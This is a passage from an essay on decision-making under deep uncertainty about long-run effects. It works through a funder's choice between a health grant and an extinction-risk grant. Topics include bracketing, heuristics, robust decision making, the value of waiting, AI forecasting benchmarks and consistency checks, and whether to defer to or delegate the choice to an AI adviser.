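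Kollin and colleagues accept that both versions can produce circles, but show that a version designed for sequences of choices avoids the losses. For a single choice among all three programmes, they suggest a rule that would permit any of them. Bracketing can therefore avoid the money pump, but a recommendation between two programmes is provisional until the donor has considered the others.

### Simple procedures and robust plans

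Thorstad and Mogensen think it is often clearer how someone should make a decision than which option they should choose. A person deciding when to get up should quickly consider the next few hours. A donor with 500 dollars should, if possible, let a larger organisation decide how to spend it. A donor with a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of programmes meant to affect the far future. The funder's 10 million dollars probably justifies some modelling too.

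Simple procedures, or *heuristics*, save effort, but they can also be more accurate. Thorstad and Mogensen explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance is how much its predictions change when we fit it to different data. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last may reduce the bias slightly but raise the variance by more, because the model fits accidental patterns in the data. Similarly, if the errors in a model's estimates of a programme's remote effects are much larger than the effects themselves, ignoring those effects is more accurate than taking the estimates at face value.

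Researchers can test a model of cars against real cars, but they cannot test a model of a health programme's total long-term effects in the same way, because nobody has observed those effects. Thorstad and Mogensen list this lack of testing as a reason to be wary of complicated models. It also makes it hard to show that a simple model does better, as DiGiovanni's normative premise requires. The case for heuristics is therefore strongest for everyday decisions, where extra thought takes considerable effort and is unlikely to help.

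*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, is a more demanding approach for large decisions. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first agreeing on how likely each combination is. They then look for the conditions under which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well under a wide range of assumptions, even if another would do better in the most likely case. Water planners in the western United States have used the method to prepare for uncertain rainfall and demand.

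Suppose the funder's analysts find that the low values of *p* come mainly from publishing the catalogue of dangerous viruses. If the programme showed the catalogue only to vetted laboratories, *p* might range from 0.505 to 0.55, and the programme would be worth between 10,000 and 100,000 lives. Its best case would be half as good as before, but the revised programme would beat the health programme under every assignment, so the funder would no longer need a special rule to choose between them.

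This is an advantage over rules that take the list of options as fixed. But the analysts can find only the failures their model includes. They also choose which combinations of assumptions to run, so a plan that succeeds in 90% of the runs doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of success.

### Waiting and learning

The funder could also keep the money while looking for evidence about *p*. In the earlier example of a ten-year wait, the delayed risk programme was worth 900,000 lives if it turned out to help. If the funder has a chance *q* of learning the answer, and gives to the health programme unless the answer is good, this plan is worth

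2,000 + 898,000 × *p* × *q*

lives. If the funder is certain to learn the answer, that is between 406,100 and 540,800 lives, more than either programme under every *p* in the range. Even if learning is uncertain, the plan beats both programmes throughout the range when *q* is above about 37%. Maximality can therefore require waiting, although it permits either programme when the funder has to choose today.

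The calculation assumes that the health programme can save 2,000 people in ten years' time, but they won't be the same people, and those who need help now may be dead by then. Waiting can also have effects that the calculation leaves out. For example, research on dangerous viruses might give someone the idea of misusing them, or the funder's successors might spend the money on something harmful. If waiting raised the risk of extinction by one in 20 million, the expected loss of 500,000 lives would outweigh its advantage at some values of *p*. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that gathering evidence can't be a general cure for cluelessness, because we are just as clueless about the effects of gathering it. A comment on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* adds that bracketing may set aside the value of information along with the other effects it leaves out.

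Vinding thinks research and flexible resources such as money are still among the best-supported options. He argues that unawareness counts partly in their favour, because people can use them to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. He also cites studies that find adults' core values fairly stable, which gives people some reason to trust their future selves. DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't help if the unintended effects are probably larger than the intended ones. But the effects of spending the money now are at least as hard to foresee, so his objection doesn't favour doing that instead.

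#### The Learning Trap

Waiting can mean doing nothing, but some evidence comes only from acting. *The Learning Trap*, an early competition entry submitted by dan.pandori (2026), tests this idea with simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, each agent chooses 500 times between ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The interventions' true values come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about half are harmful. After trying an intervention, the agent sees its value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Three of the four agents use these results to update their beliefs, and the fourth chooses at random. The table shows each agent's average total over 300 runs.

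| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Starts with one probability assignment and increasingly favours what seems best | About 661 |
| Free picker | Starts with a range of assignments and picks at random among the options maximality permits | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Starts with the same range, but acts only if an intervention's lowest estimate is above zero | 0 |
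| Random | Picks any of the ten interventions | Near 0 |

The difference between the precise agent and the free picker isn't statistically significant. The defaulter didn't act in any run. Its initial estimates for every intervention ranged from −1.5 to +1.5, and it never collected the evidence that would have narrowed them. The free picker started with all 11 options permissible and had fewer than two left on average by step 100.

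The defaulter's rule is close to worst-case choice, so the result is evidence against using that rule where people can learn from their actions, but not against maximality, which the free picker follows. DiGiovanni objected that the unawareness argument was never a case for inaction by default, since inaction is unranked too.

The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess unrelated to the truth did no better than tossing a coin. This result follows directly from the design, but the essay presents it as a concession to DiGiovanni about isolated choices without feedback.

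The third model compares staying in a familiar area, worth 1 per step, with exploring an unfamiliar one. With probability *f*, the unfamiliar area is favourable and worth 2 per step. Otherwise, the explorer suffers a single loss of 50 and goes home, having also lost one step. Over *T* steps, exploring is worth

*f* × 2*T* + (1 − *f*) × (*T* − 51),

which is more than *T* if *f* is above 51/(*T* + 51). The threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. If the evidence allows any *f* from 15% to 90%, exploring is therefore better under every assignment once there are more than 289 steps. An agent can sometimes rank policies without being able to say whether its next action will help or harm.

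This result depends on three assumptions that favour exploring: a single visit reveals everything that matters, the loss is never more than 50, and the explorer survives to use what it has learned. If the explorer instead did not survive an unfavourable area and the total was then zero, exploring would be worth *f* × 2*T*. It would be the better choice only if *f* were above one half, however many steps there were. The range from 15% to 90% includes values on both sides of one half, so it would never give a ranking.

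DiGiovanni also objected that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action is good on balance. Nobody knows how many steps remain, so the eventual benefits of learning may not outweigh the harm done along the way. dan.pandori replied that the disagreement was mainly empirical, about how clueless people are and how quickly they can become less so. The funder could learn from a small pilot whether laboratories use the catalogue to make vaccines, but not how much the catalogue has changed the chance of extinction.

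## Using AI for parts of the analysis

The funder could use an AI system for part of the work, much as dan.pandori did for those simulations. The system would propose scenarios, build models, estimate probabilities, check them against one another and look for reasons to reverse the verdict. A person would still choose the grant. Mistakes in some of these tasks take longer to discover than in others. A programming error may show up within minutes and a bad forecast of next month's inflation within weeks, but the funder may never find out that *p* was 0.49 when the model used 0.51.

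### Proposing scenarios

An AI system can list possible outcomes far faster than a person. Each sensible entry moves a possibility out of the funder's catch-all category so that someone can examine it. Companies already pay for such lists. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting startup Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry.

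A reviewer can easily spot a bad entry in a list of outcomes, but not a missing one. Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. If one system lists 40 outcomes and another lists 50, with 20 on both lists, the second system found half of the first system's outcomes. If it also found half of all the others, there are about 100 outcomes, and the two lists together cover 70. But language models learn from much the same text, so they may overlook the same outcomes. If 32 outcomes appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of about 63, with 58 already listed. The lists would look nearly complete even if both systems had overlooked the same 40 outcomes.

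*Introducing talkie* describes a language model trained only on text from before 1931, an extreme case of a shared blind spot. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers ruled out a second world war and described a 2026 with steamships. A current system draws on far more information, but its scenarios for 2120 are also based on what people had written by the time it was trained.

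AI lists can also change what people think of themselves. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. The same could happen with scenarios. Suppose ten analysts working alone each think of the same three outcomes and five that nobody else mentions, which makes 53 different outcomes. If they all start from the same AI list of 20 and each adds a different outcome, each analyst considers 21 outcomes instead of eight, but the group considers only 30. They can avoid this by writing their own lists before they see the AI's.

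### Building and running models

If an AI system writes the code, the funder could build several models of extinction risk instead of one and see whether they rank the grants the same way. The funder can find coding errors by running cases with known answers. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, simulated civilisations should last 1,000 years on average, and a grant that does nothing should leave every simulated history unchanged. These tests would not catch a wrong assumption about who will use the virus catalogue.

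Weather forecasting is a good test of how well AI works when small differences multiply. Older, physics-based models solve equations for the movement of the air. AI models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. An earlier estimate had put the data needed for such forecasts at around 10^30 years. That number was a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, as is the count of scenarios in a millennium.

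The AI models also lack the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, a tiny difference in the starting state grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing the starting error further helps less and less. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not see this rapid growth in the AI models they trained on weather data, which they attribute to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them with about one-seventh the error of a network trained on the full data. Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model, stays useful for 9.3 days when it forecasts in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days when it uses one-hour steps.

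This supports the funder's use of broad scenario classes, since a coarse model can forecast better than a detailed one. But weather researchers know their coarse models work from comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tests four recent AI models. It also concludes that future models need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably, and the funder's calculation is mostly about an extreme event.

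Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. This method needs the future weather as an input, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. The same conditions reduced the error by at most 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

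Even in the adjusted forecasts, the error doubled every 5.8 days for most of the first two weeks. At that rate, halving the starting error extends a forecast by 5.8 days, and extending it by a year would require a starting error about 10^19 times smaller. AI has made forecasts up to two weeks ahead better and cheaper, but this work hasn't yet shown forecasters how to predict beyond that.

### Estimating probabilities

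AI systems now forecast events weeks or months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found superforecasters clearly ahead. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017 Brier points. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

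The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between a team of AI bots and a team of professional forecasters. It also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports the Cup's latest result in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a set of 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. AI agents answering them can search only for information published before that date.

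| Test | Time to the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2025 | About a month for a sample question | Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, 0.081 for superforecasters |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Systems join the main ranking after 50 days | No significant difference between the top system and superforecasters |
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | Months | Bots behind professionals by 20.03 points (95% interval 11.41 to 28.63) |
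| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Less than five months | Bots behind by 1.25 points (95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead) |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Up to a season, ending in September | AI systems first, second and fifth |
| FABench | About three months at most | Brier score of about 0.17 for the best agent, against 0.25 for always answering 50% |

The Brier scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some sets of questions are harder than others.

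The evidence for parity on ForecastBench has two weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this sets improving systems against a fixed human record, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 forecasters did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it, so a system could do well by copying the price. FABench is more convincing on this point because it kept market prices out of the agents' searches, and the best three agents still scored slightly above the market, though on only 54 questions.

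FABench's agents did worse on average than a flat 50% on about a quarter of the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every favourite a 75% chance would also be on the wrong side a quarter of the time, so this rate alone isn't alarming. But Wang and colleagues also found mistakes in the records of the agents' research. Some agents chose unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

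The funder could use such a system to forecast near-term steps in the risk programme, such as whether laboratories will ask for the virus catalogue within a year. Scoring a few hundred of its forecasts on similar questions would show how far to trust it.

### From months to decades

Better forecasters can predict further ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Another fivefold gain would extend that range to only about four years. Nobody knows how much more forecasting can improve. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. The post still gives about a 70% chance that AI will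 go far beyond the best human forecasters.

More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked some 30 language models for ranges of possible values, with limits such as a figure that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. On measles outbreaks from before the vaccine, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate 16 weeks ahead. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.64 to −0.42. The more capable models extended the early growth more aggressively, so their upper estimates were much too high for most outbreaks once cases crashed. When a simulated series grew in a straight line before a similar crash, the more capable models did better.

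The problem didn't appear on the measles data when Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions, the usual format in forecasting benchmarks. A good record on such questions is therefore weak evidence that an AI forecasts extreme values well, and those values can dominate a long-range expected value, as they did in Tarsney's model.

The funder also needs a *causal* forecast of what the grant would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier, and that experts still rank them below top superforecasters on these. One proposal is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system, while forty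 make about a trillion. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasts about new technology, which the risk programme depends on, also have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous maths problems, by the end of the year. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI that November. One miss is weak evidence, but the post describes similar underestimates every year.

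An AI system's skill at forecasting events months ahead can still help if the funder can connect *p* to events that will happen soon. Suppose *p* is 0.55 if at least 20 laboratories use the catalogue within a year, and 0.48 if fewer do. With a 60% chance that at least 20 do, *p* is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.522, and the risk programme is worth 44,000 lives. An error of ten percentage points in the 60% changes the result by 14,000 lives, and the system's scores on similar questions would show whether it tends to make such errors. The same error in the 0.55 changes the result by 120,000 lives, and no record of one-year forecasts would reveal it.

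A more direct test would give a system only the knowledge available in 1975 and score its forecasts for 2000. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, points out that language models can't forget or suppress what they have learned, so researchers would need models trained only on old text. Talkie's developers have begun to try this. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for their model to predict than descriptions of earlier ones. The difficulty rose markedly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Unfamiliar words would also make the text harder to predict, so this result doesn't directly measure forecasting ability.

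### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

Metaculus's Autocast tool will give a probability for almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which the tool was asked whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. We can't score its answer for decades, but we can check now whether it is consistent with the tool's other answers.

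*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and two wordings of one question should get the same answer. Another check compares a direct estimate with the one implied by its parts. In the catalogue example, the estimates of 60%, 0.55 and 0.48 imply that *p* is 0.522. If the system answers 0.55 when the funder asks for *p* directly, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. Using 0.55 instead of 0.522 changes the expected value by 56,000 lives.

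One way to measure inconsistency is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models about the next day's return on a stock. One model's answer put the chance that the return would fall in one range at 40%, the chance for the adjacent range at 38.33%, and the chance for the two ranges together at 81.67%, though it should have been 78.33%. Someone could buy a one-dollar bet on each separate range for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a one-dollar bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever happened, leaving a guaranteed profit of about three cents.

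The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for the most consistent of 15 models to 20 cents for the least. In the model studied most closely, inconsistency rose when the questions linked several days or several stocks, which is a bad sign for forecasts that link events over decades. Newer models pass simple checks, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that they often fail when they have to average over hidden possibilities, as in the catalogue example. The most consistent of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average mismatch equivalent to about two percentage points for probabilities near one half, which is 20 times the distance from 0.5 to the funder's break-even point of 0.501.

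More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, inconsistency on one check of conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms. They have therefore prepared 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which can be used to rank forecasters before the outcomes are known. But adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

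Consistent answers can be badly wrong. A system that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. In the funder's case, a system also passes if it gives 0.55 as the figure for when 20 laboratories use the catalogue, and therefore 0.522 for *p*. But if the correct figure is 0.50, *p* is 0.492 and the programme's expected effect is a loss of 16,000 lives.

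### Looking for reasons to reverse the verdict

At *p* = 0.522, an overlooked effect that lowered *p* by 0.022 would put the health programme ahead. An AI system can search widely for such effects. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic.

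Finding a reason for doubt helps only if the system also gives it enough weight. Merrill and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. Its answer included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central estimate followed the existing trend and was roughly seven million times too high. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes similar failures, in which agents stuck to historical patterns that no longer applied.

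The funder can test a system by planting mistakes in a copy of the analysis, such as a double-counted benefit or an omitted group of users. If the system finds eight out of ten, it probably misses a fair number of real mistakes of the same kinds. The test doesn't measure how well the system finds kinds of mistake that the funder didn't think to plant.

An AI asked for objections will also produce them when the verdict is sound, so someone has to judge them. Mathematicians can leave much of that judgement to a computer. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checked version in Lean was ready the next day. If only one attempted proof in a million is correct, the checker can reject the others and keep that one. It could also verify that the risk programme is better whenever *p* is above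 0.501, but it couldn't determine whether *p* is above that threshold.

Without a reliable check, a larger search can make the result worse. Suppose an AI system evaluates 1,000 grants that would all save no lives, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10,000 lives. On average, the best-looking grant will seem to save about 32,000 lives. With a million grants, it will seem to save about 49,000. The funder could ask for a fresh estimate of the winning grant from a system that wasn't given the first one. If the new errors are independent, the new estimate will be zero on average and expose the mistake. But if both systems learned the same mistaken assumption from the same text, the second estimate may be wrong in the same way.

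## Deciding whether to hand the choice to an AI

Suppose the funder has tested the best available AI system in all these ways, and it now reports *p* = 0.52. At that probability, the risk programme is worth 40,000 lives and the health programme 2,000. The funder could treat the report as *advice*, so that the system recommends a programme and a person decides. The funder could also choose *limited delegation*, letting the system commit the money itself within limits a person has set beforehand, such as a list of permitted recipients and a ceiling on each payment. Or the funder could *postpone* the choice and keep the money until better systems exist.

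Advice can turn into delegation without anyone intending it. Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* contrasts an "AI advisor" with an "AI CEO". The adviser explains how a decision would improve a measure people understand. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People would then decide whether to do so and judge the results. The CEO pursues a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess move justified only by an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies, so its users have to follow it blindly. A report that *p* is 0.52 rather than 0.50 is closer to the chess move. If the funder acts on that number without being able to check it, the system has made the choice, even though a person formally approved it.

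### When a possible error matters

An error of 0.02 in the reported value of *p* can reverse the decision. If *p* is really 0.50, the risk programme is worth nothing, and the funder has given up the chance to save 2,000 lives. If *p* is 0.48, the programme does harm equal to the loss of 40,000 lives.

The possibility of such an error doesn't by itself change the ranking of the two programmes, though. Suppose the funder thinks *p* is either 0.52, as reported, or 0.50. The risk programme's expected value is then 40,000 lives multiplied by the probability that the report is right. This exceeds the health programme's expected value unless the funder is more than 95% sure that the report is wrong.

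Random errors in either direction also often leave the verdict unchanged. Suppose that before the report, the funder's estimate of *p* was 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the report's error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula that Thorstad borrows from Gabaix and Laibson shrinks the reported advantage to a fifth of its size, so the best estimate of *p* becomes 0.504 and the risk programme is worth 8,000 lives. The estimate falls below the break-even point only if the standard deviation of the report's error is more than about 4.4 times that of the funder's earlier estimate.

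An error with no known probability is a bigger problem. If the funder knows only that the report could be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, *p* could be anything from 0.50 to 0.54. The risk programme is then worth between 0 and 80,000 lives, and the funder again cannot rank the options. So a more capable adviser settles the choice only if the funder also has evidence about the size and usual direction of the adviser's errors.

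### Deferring to a better-informed adviser

An AI system can keep thousands of effects in one model, apply the same standard to every grant, and find considerations that a committee would miss. Philosophers also have a more general argument for following such an adviser. If someone shares your aims, knows everything you know and more, and would prefer one option, you seem to have a reason to prefer it too.

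In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) assumes that you defer to someone whenever you think their beliefs lead to better decisions than yours. By this standard, even if the system knows a great deal, the funder needs grounds for thinking that its estimates of *p* lead to better grants than the funder's own estimates would.

Whether they do depends partly on why *p* is uncertain. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a reply to DiGiovanni, treats unawareness as a limit on how much thinking a person can do. It assumes that a rational thinker can't predict which way further reflection will move their estimate. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the system will report 0.52 and a 40% chance that it will report 0.48. The funder's own *p* should then already be 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.504, which makes the risk programme worth 8,000 lives.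 If the funder trusts the system, asking it first is worth 0.6 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 24,800 lives, because the funder would give the money to the health programme if the system reported 0.48.

Handing the choice to an AI works if the funder only needs help with the reasoning. If evidence is missing, an AI that gives a single number has used an assumption in its place.

#### When the adviser has no ranking either

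Deference gives odd results when the adviser can't rank the options. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a person who has no preference between A and B, and still has none after A is slightly improved. The funder is in this position if *p* could be anything from 0.45 to 0.6, since saving another 100 lives through either programme would still leave them unranked.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which programme goes in the left envelope and which in the right, and choosing the left saves 100 extra lives. The left seems clearly better, because each programme is equally likely to be in either envelope. But an adviser who had looked inside and faced the same range for *p* would have no preference, however the coin had landed. A funder who deferred to that adviser could therefore choose either envelope, and might forgo the 100 extra lives for nothing.

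In later work, Hare calls one response Prospectism, under which people should choose the option with the better prospects, here the left-hand envelope. He calls the other Deferentialism, under which people may adopt the attitude their better-informed self would have. According to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare considers the choice between them a difficult, open problem but favours Prospectism. Prospectism seems right in the envelope case, because the left-hand envelope is better by exactly 100 lives under every value of *p*. The funder has reason to follow an adviser who ranks the options, but an adviser's lack of a ranking doesn't make every choice equally reasonable.

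Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a similar case to argue that outcomes can always be ranked. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are so different that neither is better, nor are they equally good. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly happier artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, so it seems better. Yet neither of its results is better than either result of the first. Anyone who accepts that some lives can't be ranked must therefore give up one of two plausible principles. The first is that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better. The second is that a lottery can be better only if one of its results is better than some result of the other.

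If Tarsney and colleagues are right, a fully informed adviser would always have a ranking to give, but their argument doesn't establish what that ranking is. DiGiovanni makes a similar point in *Cluelessness*, in reply to the objection that refusing to rank options violates principles of deference. DiGiovanni argues that we can't learn the expected consequences of A or B on our actual evidence from such principles, so they can't justify preferring either on impartial grounds. The reply is convincing for the funder, who measures every outcome in lives and so can already rank the outcomes. The funder can't rank the options for lack of a value for *p*, and an argument that a ranking must exist doesn't provide that value.

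### Whether a stronger machine would judge better

Theorems about hard problems limit machines as well as people. After surveying such results for planning, inference, logic and learning, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that developers should aim for the best decisions possible with limited time, memory and knowledge. People face the same limits with less computing power, so this conclusion doesn't show that they should keep the decision. Stenseke adds that some problems too hard for people may be manageable for machines.

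The writer Gwern makes a stronger case for machines in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay reconstructs the opposing argument that complexity theory will keep AI weak. According to that argument, most important problems are so hard that anyone can solve only small cases. Even the best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain slightly more from each, and make little difference in the long run.

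Gwern rejects nearly every step of the argument. A problem can be very hard in the worst case but fairly easy in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Some hardness results also depend on unproved conjectures that could be false. The exponential time hypothesis was one such conjecture until October 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked refutation of it. Even when two agents face the same growth in difficulty, one may have thousands of times more computing power or a much faster program.

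Small advantages can also build up. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If there were no draws, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, if *p* is 0.52, one grant has a 52% chance of helping, but 1,000 such independent grants have about an 89% chance of helping more often than they harm.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't greatly outperform people. But the chess program only has to play better than Carlsen, while the funder needs an estimate accurate enough to tell whether *p* is above or below 0.501. A system could estimate *p* far better than any person and still be off by 0.02.

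#### Diminishing returns over long horizons

Barak and Edelman think the advantage of processing more information shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Complicated models beat simple ones at predicting the weather a few days ahead, but further ahead, neither does better than the seasonal average. If politics and economics behave similarly, extra ability to process information will help most over medium horizons and very little beyond them. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as the head of a company.

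They support this with Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85. If processing information were the key to long-range leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This evidence is weak. In the same data, leaders' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that ability does help. Boards also select leaders for other qualities, and differences among people may be a poor guide to a machine far outside the human range.

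One commenter replied that an AI system needs only a single long-range strategy that people can't match. Another objected that scientists have long-term goals too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. But mathematicians can check each step of such a programme, so a long project doesn't always mean a long wait for feedback.

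AI progress since 2022 fits this distinction. OpenAI's models have refuted the exponential time hypothesis and proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and a computer checked both proofs. AI systems have also roughly matched the best human forecasters over periods of months. Companies now use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, to train their leading models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often score the result. The essay's premise that this method had achieved little outside games and other simple settings is therefore out of date.

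None of this tests judgement over a century, and some of the evidence supports the essay. In the measles study by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 weeks ahead. Ability may still sometimes help with distant effects, since a better reasoner might notice that someone could misuse the catalogue. But the progress so far is much better evidence that AI can do long, checkable work than that it can estimate *p*.

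### Training and testing without feedback

Barak and Edelman explain why long horizons make training difficult. Suppose a system makes one decision a month and receives a reward only after a century. If each decision has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through all 1,200 decisions about six times in a million attempts. It also can't go back to an earlier decision and try a different one, as a chess program can.

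Developers could reward shorter steps instead, but somebody has to decide which steps lead to a good future. Stenseke describes a standard result on how many examples a system needs in order to learn a rule. To find a rule that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

*n* = (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

examples, where *H* is the number of candidate rules. The result assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that the examples resemble the cases to come. With a million candidates, an error rate of 2% and a 5% probability of failure, this gives about 840 examples. For century-scale grants, each example would need a known effect on the far future, and nobody has even one.

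A system can still learn from related cases, but it has to assume which similarities matter. Stenseke illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts sun or rain. If every sequence of sunny and rainy days is equally likely, every forecasting method is right half the time on average, however much past weather data it uses. To apply lessons from two-year grants to the next thousand years, the system must assume that some patterns continue, and success over two years doesn't show that they do.

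As a partial test, DiGiovanni suggests that researchers could compare forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often new considerations have overturned earlier conclusions, and see which methods still perform well where such reversals are more common. An adviser that did well even in the least stable fields would deserve more trust, although the far future may be less stable than any of them.

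#### Stated reasons and repeated opinions

The funder probably can't make up for the missing record by reading the system's reasons, because evidence from 2026 suggests that they are a poor guide to how it reached its number. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a currency reform in its answer about Brazilian prices, but its central forecast didn't account for the reform. Even in the most consistent model that Potash tested, the average mismatch between related answers was as large as the error that would reverse the funder's verdict.

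A better test is to change one of the stated reasons and ask for the estimate again. If the system lists misuse of the catalogue as the main danger, the funder can add that only vetted laboratories will see the catalogue. If the estimate stays at 0.52, the danger probably had little influence on it. A rise would show that the danger affects the estimate, but not that it is given the right weight.

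Asking more copies of the same system adds surprisingly little. Suppose each report has a typical error of 0.02 and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8. The typical error of the average of *n* reports is

0.02 × √(0.8 + 0.2/*n*),

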